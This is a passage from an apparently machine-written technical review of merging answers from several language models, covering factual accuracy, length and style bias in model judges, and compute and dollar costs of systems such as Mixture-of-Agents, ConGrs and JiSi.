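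A better final answer does not guarantee more accurate facts in the explanation. Four models, three designs and three tasks gave 36 comparisons with a single model, and combining improved the task score in 23 of them. The rate of false or unsupported claims changed by a clear margin in only 12, falling in 4, all for GPT-5.4-mini, and rising in 8, all for the other three models. On medical exam questions, GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell from 15.3% of claims alone to 13.1% with a panel, while Llama 3.2 3B's rose from 29.7% to 32.6%.

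The panel's moderator kept only conclusions that at least two of three members supported, but even that rule didn't reliably remove errors. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, it lowered the share of claims that a reference contradicted from 5.6% to 4.9%, but raised the share that no reference could confirm or refute from 14.7% to 17.4%.

The choice of aggregator mattered more than the number of agents. Going from three agents to seven changed almost nothing. When GPT-5.4-mini replaced Llama as the aggregator over the same Llama drafts, contradicted claims fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. The rate was about the same, 4.2%, when GPT-5.4-mini answered alone, so merging the Llama drafts was no more accurate than asking GPT-5.4-mini directly. All of these systems ran without search and with reasoning switched off, and Jang and colleagues didn't measure what the justifications left out.

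Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025) got more consistent gains in *Sample, Align, Synthesize* by comparing answers passage by passage. Their system, ConGrs, samples five answers from one model and finds the wording they share with an algorithm designed for aligning protein sequences. A second model groups the remaining passages by meaning. ConGrs keeps the passages that appear in at least a chosen share of the answers, and the second model repairs the grammar, or declines to answer if too little is left.

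ConGrs was tested on questions that a model should refuse because they rest on a false premise or ask for references supporting something untrue. It kept passages found in at least half of the answers. The table gives the rate of made-up content.

| Test and model | Average answer | Plain merge by a language model | ConGrs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premises, Qwen2.5 72B | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| False premises, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
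| References, Qwen2.5 72B | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| References, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| References, OLMo 2 32B | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Simply asking a language model to write the consensus gave worse results on false premises and much better results on references for two of the three models. ConGrs did better in every row. Much of its gain comes from refusing to answer, which is always right in this test.

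On biographies, where refusing does count against a method, ConGrs raised the share of true claims over an average answer, by up to 31% according to the paper's abstract and 56% according to its introduction. It did so partly by writing less. In a small comparison with a method that analyses every claim separately, ConGrs produced 19 true and 8.6 false claims per biography, and the other method produced 27.3 true and 20.8 false.

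ConGrs treats a claim that only one answer contains as a probable mistake, whereas Council instructs its analyst to keep such claims if they are useful. Either policy can be right, depending on how the answers were produced. If one model answers five times from memory, a detail that appears only once is often a guess, but if different models search the web, such a detail may come from a page that the others missed. An aggregator that received the source of each claim could distinguish these cases, but most aggregators receive only the finished answers.

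### What an aggregator can check without sources

Disagreement between candidate answers is the easiest sign of an error to spot. If two candidates give different dates for the same event, at least one is wrong. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) describes a method that sends a question to several models, measures how much their answers vary, and treats wide variation as a sign that they are guessing. The method needs no reference material, but it misses mistakes that the models share.

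An aggregator can also look for claims that contradict each other within one answer, redo calculations, and check that two figures cover the same year and population before comparing them. In the clinical tests, on questions about patients' discharge notes, GPT-5.4-mini's layered system reduced the share of claims involved in a contradiction from 0.7% to 0.1%, but Llama's system with the same design increased it from 1.5% to 2.9%. The judge agreed with human annotators least on this measure, so these small percentages should be read with some caution.

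Finally, a separate model can check whether each sentence of the merged answer is supported by at least one candidate, as the provenance gate does with a debate. This would catch invented claims and invented agreements, but not errors already in the candidates.

The aggregator then has to be able to use the corrections. When Jang and colleagues showed each model a list of its own flagged errors and had it rewrite its justification, GPT-5.4-mini cut its contradicted claims by 53% and DeepSeek cut its errors by 16% to 31%, depending on the type of error. Llama 3.2 3B did not measurably improve and introduced new contradictions at about twice the rate of the others.

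## How does merging change length and style, and does that mislead the judges?

A merged answer can win because its facts are better or because of its style. When an aggregator merges answers, it also changes their length, formatting, tone and confidence. This *style drift* may influence the model judges that provide most of the evidence for merging open-ended answers.

### Why merged answers tend to grow

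Suppose three candidates each make ten points, of which six appear in all three and four appear in no other candidate. Together they make 18 different points. An aggregator that keeps the shared points and half of the others, roughly what Wu and colleagues measured, ends up with 12. If it uses as many words per point as the candidates do, its answer is 20% longer than any of them.

The usual prompts push the same way. The Mixture-of-Agents prompt asks for a "comprehensive" reply, as does Wu and colleagues' writer prompt, and neither sets a length limit. On the other hand, an aggregator can say once what three candidates each said at length, so merging doesn't always produce the longest answer. These are the averages from Wu and colleagues' test:

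| Answer | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 alone (the aggregator) | 2,277 | 50.19 |
| Grok's one-call merge | 4,101 | 69.12 |
| Standard Council, also written by Grok | 4,746 | 70.98 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone (best member) | 5,333 | 70.52 |

Grok wrote about twice as much when it merged answers as when it answered alone. But Council's answers were still 11% shorter than Claude's, and the one-call merge's were 23% shorter. Council tied with Claude despite writing less, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the tie. It could explain part of Council's 1.87-point lead over the one-call merge, whose answers were shorter. Wu and colleagues plotted the length and score differences between those two systems and say that only a separate controlled test could show whether the judge prefers longer answers.

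The older Mixture-of-Agents results also show some growth in length. On FLASK, a benchmark that scores 12 skills separately, the merged answers scored higher on correctness, factuality and completeness than those of Qwen1.5-110B, the model that did the merging. They scored lower on conciseness, and Wang and colleagues call them marginally more verbose.

### One voice in place of several

The aggregator also rewrites the material in its own style. In the example about the song "Smooth", Qwen1.5-110B wrote both the merged answer and one of the six candidates, and Wang and colleagues note that the merged answer strongly favours Qwen's own material. An even-toned paragraph can also leave out doubts expressed in one candidate.

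Direct measurements of how much variety merging removes are hard to find, but *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of variety in model outputs, describes how repeated answers from one model settle on the same ideas and how independently trained models produce similar ones. The candidates may therefore vary less than you would expect from their number, and a user who gets only the merged answer can't see even that limited variety.

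Editing a model's draft doesn't fully restore a personal voice. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited model-written drafts. The edited texts were still closer in style to the model's writing than to what people wrote unaided, and they resembled one another more than they resembled each person's unaided writing. The experiment didn't involve merging, but an aggregator also gives the user a model-written draft. Someone who wants a speech or a personal letter might do better to pick one candidate answer with a good voice and borrow facts from the rest.

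### Length control changes who wins

Wang and colleagues published two win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for each system, one raw and one adjusted for length. Both come from the same comparisons with the same GPT-4 baseline.

| System | Raw | Length-controlled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-Agents, GPT-4o as last aggregator | 78.7% | 65.7% | −13.0 |
| WizardLM alone (best member) | 62.3% | 51.3% | −11.0 |
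| Mixture-of-Agents, Qwen1.5-110B last | 59.8% | 65.1% | +5.3 |
| Mixture-of-Agents with two layers, Qwen1.5-72B last | 57.0% | 59.3% | +2.3 |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.3% | 57.5% | +6.2 |
| Qwen1.5-110B alone | 33.8% | 43.9% | +10.1 |
| Qwen1.5-72B alone | 26.5% | 36.6% | +10.1 |

Whether the all-open mixture beat its best member, WizardLM, depends on the adjustment. GPT-4o's lead over Qwen1.5-110B as the last aggregator also shrank from 18.9 points before the adjustment to 0.6 after it.

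The last column also suggests which systems wrote long answers, since the adjustment generally lowers their scores. The adjustment raised GPT-4o's score by 6.2 points when it worked alone but lowered it by 13.0 when it was the aggregator, so GPT-4o apparently went from writing shorter answers than the baseline to writing longer ones. Both Qwen models gained less from the adjustment as aggregators than alone, so all three models seem to have written more when they merged, as Grok did two years later. Because the size of each change depends on more than length, only the direction is informative.

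The merge with GPT-4o as last aggregator is the most convincing of these results, because it beat WizardLM and GPT-4o in both columns.

### How the adjustment works

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a statistical model to the judge's verdicts. It predicts the log-odds that a system's answer beats the baseline's:

log-odds = system + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction

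The first term is the system's strength relative to the baseline. The middle term is the judge's response to length, with φ fitted separately for each system. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer than its rival gains little from extra length. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the model, Dubois and colleagues set the middle term to zero and compute the resulting win rate.

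For example, suppose the system and instruction terms add up to 0.4, φ is 0.8 and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, which raises the predicted win rate from 60% to 73%.

To test the adjustment, Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer as concisely or in as much detail as possible. Its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. After the adjustment, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98, though a difference of that size could still be luck (p = 0.07).

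Reward models can also give longer answers higher scores, which matters when they are used to select answers. In the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, three systems built with the reward model PairRM wrote answers 7% to 28% longer than the baseline's. Each dropped eight places when Dubois and colleagues controlled for length.

The adjustment may penalize merged answers unfairly, because they are often longer for a good reason and the regression can't distinguish an extra correct point from padding. The concise GPT-4 still scored 8 points below the ordinary GPT-4 after the adjustment, perhaps because its short answers left things out. Li and colleagues used the adjusted rate to compare Self-MoA with a mixture of models, so the same doubt applies to the 6.6-point lead they found.

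The adjustment also does not correct for other biases. Dubois and colleagues mention judges' preference for lists and for their own output, and suggest adding terms for such features to the regression, but they tested only length.

### Do newer judges still prefer longer answers?

Recent results conflict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026. On MT-Bench, the difference in length between answers had almost no correlation with the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). The researchers warn that they used only one set of judging instructions.

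In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 *Guardian* science articles and four judges compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The correlation between length and verdict was about 0.25.

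The results of the two experiments probably disagree because the tasks were different. The age of the judges can't be the reason, since GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B took part in both. Zarei and colleagues' summaries were so alike that the judges had little else to go on, while answers on MT-Bench differ more in quality. Comparing a merged answer with its best candidate is more like comparing those summaries, especially since the aggregator takes most of its text from the candidates.

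Some of the preference for length is also justified. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), all five judges usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, with accuracies of 0.88 to 1.00. When the extra text was filler, three still favoured the longer answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked it down. A merge that adds padding could therefore win or lose depending on the judge.

Judges can still be biased when length is controlled. When Zarei and colleagues forced all the summaries to nearly the same length, the longer of each pair won only 57% of the time, but their position in the prompt then became the main problem. Swapping the order of two summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In most settings the judges favoured the summary next to the article.

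### Judges prefer writing like their own

Model judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured this with the open families Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. A judge from a strong family may support that family's answers because they are better, so the researchers compared different judges on the same answers. Yi's answers, for example, got 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. All four families got more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, and the effect remained after controls for length and quality.

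Judges seem to prefer text from their own model family in large part because the wording is familiar. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge per token, and controlling for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. If that is right, an aggregator that rewrites everything in its own phrasing would make the merged answer more familiar to judges from its own family, whoever wrote the candidates. Nobody seems to have tested this on merged answers.

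This family effect could still affect some of the earlier comparisons. AlpacaEval's judge and baseline are both GPT-4 models, so WizardLM was compared against a model from the judge's own family, while GPT-4o, as last aggregator, may have written in a style similar to that family's. GPT-4o's 14.4-point lead over WizardLM is larger than any family effect that Awuni and colleagues measured, so the effect probably doesn't explain all of it. In OpenRouter's May test, Gemini 3 Flash merged the cheap panel's answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded them. That might have helped the panel against GPT-5.5, but not much against its own best member, Gemini 3 Flash.

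A detailed rubric doesn't stop judges from favoring their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas". When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it themselves. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. It was milder than in pairwise comparison, but worse for criteria that describe faults than for those that describe merits.

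Hiding the models' names doesn't help much either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the effect. The judges apparently favor answers like their own even without labels showing who wrote them.

### What people prefer

Human ratings of merged answers are scarce. When the simulated committee was deadlocked, Masłowski and Chudziak's participants mostly found one report more fluent and the other more faithful, so people evidently judge fluency and faithfulness separately.

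*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) compared a single agent with a multi-agent system, which may not merge complete answers. Two evaluators from outside the research team compared the answers to 120 questions without knowing which system had written them. Model judges agreed with the evaluators less than the evaluators agreed with each other. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, though, two language researchers gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of 400 pairs, so people aren't a perfect standard.

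### What reduces the problem

An aggregator can be told to be brief, but models are bad at hitting a length target. Zarei and colleagues asked models for summaries one tenth as long as the original article. The share of first drafts within 10% of the target ranged from 60% for GPT-OSS-120B to 7% for GLM-4.5-Air. They then had a program count the words and send the draft back with the count, the target and the difference, as many times as necessary. This worked for 796 of 800 summaries. They didn't try it on merged answers, where a strict limit might make the aggregator drop points that only one candidate made. Instructions about tone and formatting are harder to enforce, because a program can't check them as easily as a word count.

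A rubric can penalize padding if it lists padding as a fault, but penalties had only a small effect in Wu and colleagues' test. Council earned 73.00 points for desired content and lost 2.01 in penalties, including 1.76 for presentation, while Claude lost 1.57 for presentation. Wu and colleagues also told the judges to look for evidence in the answer, "not length or polish alone", but didn't compare scores with and without that instruction. Because judges are more lenient about faults in their own answers, penalties work best when the judge comes from a model family that wrote none of the answers, as Wu and colleagues' DeepSeek and GLM judges did.

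A second judge helps when the first one helped produce the result it is scoring. In Maryanskyy and colleagues' experiment, the judges that had picked the winning answers never preferred the merged answer to the single-model baseline on any of the 42 tasks. Selection's lead over the baseline fell from 31 points to 11 when independent judges did the scoring. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. Adding judges can't correct a preference they all share, such as favoring longer answers.

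For pairwise comparisons, the judge should see each pair in both orders. Zarei and colleagues reduced disagreements between the two orders by 44% to 65% by also letting judges declare a tie and having them assess each criterion before deciding. This makes a judge more consistent, but its verdicts can still be wrong.

Length and style can't mislead the marking when questions have exact answers and a program checks them. Neither Khairi and colleagues' gain on geography questions nor AggLM's gain on maths competitions can come from a judge's preference for a writing style. Pombal and colleagues' results show why giving a model judge objective criteria isn't enough.

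For long answers, researchers could match the merged answer and the best candidate in length and have one outside model rewrite both in plain prose before the judge compares them. But in Lee and colleagues' experiment, rewriting did little to hide which model wrote the original. It could also change the facts, so the judge would need to check both rewrites against the originals.

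## What does merging cost, and when is it worth it?

A merged answer costs more than an answer from any one panel member, because its price includes that member's answer too. With several candidates and one merging call, the bill has three parts:

price = the candidates + the aggregator's reading + the aggregator's writing

Providers charge more for output tokens, which a model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. *Beyond Gemini-3-Pro* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists prices for 17 models, with an output token costing between 1.5 and 8 times as much as an input token. Output usually includes the model's reasoning before it answers, even when that reasoning is hidden.

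The user also waits longer. The candidates can run at the same time, but the aggregator can't start until the slowest one finishes.

### What the Council spent on half a point

Wu and colleagues recorded the tokens and seconds behind each answer. The waiting times for the two merges are lower bounds, calculated from the length of each call, assuming the candidates run in parallel.

| Per question | Input tokens | Output tokens | Wait | Score |
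|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 631 | 24,035 | 6 minutes | 70.52 |
| One-call merge, including candidates | 24,426 | 52,584 | at least 8 minutes | 69.12 |
| Standard Council, including candidates | 37,572 | 70,413 | at least 14 minutes | 70.98 |

Council wrote 2.9 times as many tokens as Claude and led by 0.47 points, though the true lead could be zero. The one-call merge wrote 2.2 times as many and scored lower, though the differently labelled Grok may explain the lower score.

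In Council, the three candidates produced 43,942 output tokens, the analyst 17,950 and the writer 8,521. The analyst received only 22,057 input tokens, so roughly half of the candidates' output was reasoning that was not passed to it. The candidates are therefore the most expensive part of a merge, and shortening the synthesis prompt saves little.

### Why token counts aren't money

Wu and colleagues didn't record the dollar cost, and we can't work it out from the token counts. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports the cost of sending the same 14,400 requests to each of four models. The bill was $80.06 for Claude Opus 5.5, $17.70 for GPT-6.1 Sol, $1.26 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and $0.43 for GPT-6 Luna. Some of that 186-fold range comes from differences in how much each model reasoned, and much of the rest from differences in price per token.

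We can apply made-up prices to the token counts above to see how this affects a merge. An expensive model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and a cheap one costs a tenth of that.

| Who is expensive | Claude alone | One-call merge | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the models | $0.36 | $0.86 | $1.17 |
| Only Claude | $0.36 | $0.41 | $0.44 |
| All except Claude | $0.04 | $0.54 | $0.84 |

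With identical token counts, Council costs 3.2, 1.2 or 23 times as much as Claude. Adding cheap models to an expensive one adds little to the total cost, but cheap models tend to be weaker, which can make the merged answer worse.

### Could one model do as well with the same budget?

When a merge beats its best member, the extra computing might deserve the credit, just as extra searching might explain OpenRouter's gains.

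Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested this on questions that require a chain of several facts. They set a cap on *thinking tokens*, meaning intermediate reasoning without the prompts and final answers. A single agent got the whole cap in one call, while each multi-agent design divided it among copies of the same model. They ran four models (Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on two question sets, FRAMES and MuSiQue. These are the average accuracies at three of their six caps:

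| Design | Last step | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential steps | Combines the steps | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel subtasks | Combines the parts | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Parallel roles | Combines the roles' outputs | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | Picks one of two answers | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
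| Ensemble | Picks one of several answers | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

The single agent had the highest average at every cap from 500 tokens up. At 100 tokens it scored lower than most of the others, but Tran and Kiela point out that no design can reason usefully with so few tokens. At 10,000 tokens, three of the multi-agent designs had almost caught up by using many more tokens. With Qwen on FRAMES, the single agent and the ensemble both scored 26.3%, but the single agent used 1,307 thinking tokens and the ensemble 5,571. The single agent stopped long before reaching the cap.

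The result is weaker evidence about merging than the paper's title suggests. Of the designs tested, the ensemble looks most like a Mixture-of-Agents, but its prompt told a judge to pick the single best answer. The candidates returned only their final answers, so the judge chose among a few short phrases with no reasoning to compare. The parallel-roles design does write a new answer from several outputs, but only two of its four workers try to answer the question. The others list relevant facts and possible pitfalls. No design mixed different models or had search tools.

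Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument. Let C be everything the single agent has in front of it, M the messages that agents pass on, and Y the correct answer. If the agents make M from C alone, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising can lose information about the answer but can't create any. The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly. When the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens in Qwen's reasoning with random ones, the sequential design did better than the single agent.

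For merging, the more important assumption is that M comes from C. A candidate from a different model or web search can contain facts that the single agent never had, and then the inequality doesn't apply. This fits the research tests, where panels with search gained much more than the panel without it.

### Equal budgets and real synthesis

Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, came closer to testing synthesis itself. The paper compares two ways to use one more call after a model has written four solutions to a maths problem. The call can merge the four solutions, or it can ignore them and solve the problem again. Farmanfarmaian tested both with Qwen3-4B on 60 competition problems, with the same limit of 16,384 output tokens, and sorted the results by how many of the four solutions were right.

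| Correct candidates | Merge | Fresh solve | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When every candidate was wrong, merging still produced the right answer 15.5% of the time. The same model did better without reading the candidates, so this is not good evidence that it combined them usefully. Showing the model similar-length solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, by 16.4 points compared with solving from scratch, so part of the harm may come from filling the prompt with distracting text.

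When at least two candidates were right, merging did far better than a fresh solve. A vote, which needs no extra model calls, scored higher than merging, though that gap could be chance. Merging is most promising when only one of four candidates is correct, because a vote usually fails then. Even in that case, the advantage over a fresh solve in Farmanfarmaian's test was too inconsistent across problems to establish that merging is better.

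Going by these figures, merging beats solving the problem from scratch overall unless about two thirds of the candidate sets contain no correct answer. This is only a rough guide, because Farmanfarmaian chose the mix of sets deliberately and tested one small model that had not been trained to merge answers.

The two calls also used different numbers of tokens and took different amounts of time, despite the equal limit. On the all-wrong sets, the merge read 18,722 tokens and wrote 1,737, while the fresh solve read 218 and wrote 8,310. The merge took about 14 seconds and the fresh solve 56. An aggregator may do worse on hard problems partly because it stops thinking sooner, as AggLM did when its candidates were poor.

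Repeated merging has beaten majority voting in a test with equal generation budgets. Recursive self-aggregation, a 2025 method from Venkatraman and colleagues, merges small groups of one model's solutions, then merges the results, and so on for ten rounds. In scores Farmanfarmaian quotes for the same Qwen model, it reached 73.2% on AIME 2025, against 68.3% for the vote, and 47.6% against 35.0% on HMMT 2025. Zhao and colleagues report that AggLM needs far fewer tokens than a vote among a larger number of solutions. On maths, synthesis can beat a vote with the same generation budget if the model is trained for it or gets several rounds.

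No similar test exists for long research answers. Raising Claude's token cap wouldn't settle the matter, because it used 24,035 tokens per question on average when Wu and colleagues allowed at least 32,768. Higher effort settings don't reliably help either. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 on Frontier-Bench, which show a score of 44.4% at the "xhigh" effort setting and 43.3% at "max", which uses more computing.

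A better comparison for the mixed panel would be two Claude answers merged in one call. That would take about 57,000 output tokens at the rates Wu and colleagues measured, close to the mixed panel's 52,584. OpenRouter's test with two Opus 4.8 answers suggests this setup would be hard to beat, at least with web search.

### Merging only when no model stands out

If merging helps on some questions and hurts on others, a program could try to tell them apart. JiSi, the system in *Beyond Gemini-3-Pro*, does this with a bank of past questions, ten open models' answers to them, and a record of which answers were right. For a new question it works as follows:

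1. It finds about 50 similar questions in the bank and scores each model by how often it got them right, counting closer matches more.
2. The three best-scoring models answer the new question. The top scorer will be the aggregator, if one is needed.
3. The program keeps the half of those similar questions that best match the new one in wording, in the models' answers and in the number of tokens they used. It then scores the models again on that half. Answer length helps because a hard question can look just like an easy one but take much longer to solve.
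4. It keeps each of the top three models whose new score is at least 80% of the highest. If only one model is left, the user gets its answer unchanged. Otherwise the aggregator merges the answers that are left.

In symbols, with g for a model's new score, the program keeps model i if

gᵢ / g_max ≥ 0.8

Tang and colleagues report two cases where this rule prevents a mistake. One question asked for the birth date of John Philip Bughaw, a child dancer. The models scored 0.840, 0.433 and 0.427, and the top model correctly answered 7 November 2008. An aggregator that read all three answers decided that only the year 2009 was reliable. The second-best score is 52% of the best, so the rule skips the merge and returns the correct date. In the other case, a puzzle with the answer 4598, the scores were 0.357, 0.282 and 0.080. The second is 79% of the first, so the rule narrowly avoids a merge that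 gave 4599.

The switch improved JiSi's average score over nine benchmarks from 71.09 to 72.15. It helped most on coding and on chat and factual questions, and little on reasoning. The switch works by removing bad inputs. On hard questions, 22% of all the candidates were right, compared with 31% of those JiSi kept. The switch depends on good scores. When Tang and colleagues added it to a version without the other two components, the average fell from 67.83 to 64.87.

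#### Is it better than the best model, and cheaper?

| System | Average over nine benchmarks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale alone (best member) | 65.59 | |
| JiSi's scoring, always returning one model's answer | 69.68 | |
| Best open model for each benchmark | 70.55 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 71.00 | $135.46 |
| JiSi | 72.15 | $63.36 |

JiSi beat its best member by 6.56 points. Picking one model per question accounts for 4.09 of those points, and merging and switching added the other 2.47. JiSi's lead over the best open model for each benchmark is 1.6 points, and about three quarters of that lead comes from Arena-Hard, where a DeepSeek model was the judge. Several of the merged models are also from DeepSeek, so the judge may have favoured the DeepSeek style. On the other eight benchmarks, JiSi and the best open model for each scored nearly the same.

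JiSi's win over Gemini 3 Pro is just as fragile, because it depends on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix. JiSi scored 41.33 on it and Gemini only 18.00, because the test allowed one response with no tools. Without that benchmark, Gemini averages 77.6 and JiSi 76.0.

JiSi's low cost mostly reflects the prices of open models. DeepSeek-V3.2 charges $0.42 per million output tokens, while Gemini 3 Pro charges $6.31. The cost table covers only closed models, so it doesn't show how much more JiSi costs than its own best member. The switch can't save much, since the program decides only after three models have answered. In Council's figures, the candidate answers made up 84% of the pipeline's output tokens and the one-call merge made up 16%.

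### Does disagreement predict a gain?

Checking whether the candidates disagree takes fewer resources than using a bank of past questions. Disagreement predicts where a better method can help, at least when a program can compare the final answers.

*MOSAIC* (2026) skips the aggregator when three candidates give the same answer to a multiple-choice question. This avoided 37% to 48% of merging calls on three benchmarks, and accuracy stayed within a point of always merging. When it also skipped the aggregator after a two-to-one vote, it avoided 85% to 90% of the calls, and accuracy still changed by less than a point. This makes it doubtful that the aggregator added anything on these questions.

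Two selection experiments found larger gains where candidates disagreed. Lee and colleagues' method beat the strongest deployable alternative by 3.2 to 6.2 points on all their maths problems, and by 5.8 to 9.5 points on those where the models' usual answers differed. In *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning* (2026), giving more weight to confident answers barely improved on a plain vote when the samples mostly agreed, but added 2.1 to 2.8 points when they disagreed strongly. The plain vote was right only about 32% of the time on those questions, so most answers were still wrong after the gain.

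When candidates disagree, a vote is likely to be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show whether any candidate is right. If none is, Farmanfarmaian's results suggest solving the problem again from scratch. Skipping the merge whenever candidates agree also gives up the chance to correct unanimous mistakes, which Fadnavis and colleagues found an aggregator could sometimes do.

Larger savings come from not generating every candidate in full. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes Aegean, a system that stops the remaining agents once enough of them agree. It used 4.4 times fewer output tokens than the full multi-agent system on grade-school maths, but only 1.3 times fewer on AIME and 1.1 times fewer on olympiad problems. The savings were smallest on hard questions, where extra answers are most likely to be useful.

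These agreement tests rely on short answers that a program can match. Measuring how much long research reports disagree would take another model call. JiSi avoids this by scoring the models instead of comparing their conclusions, but it needs a bank of similar questions with already graded answers.
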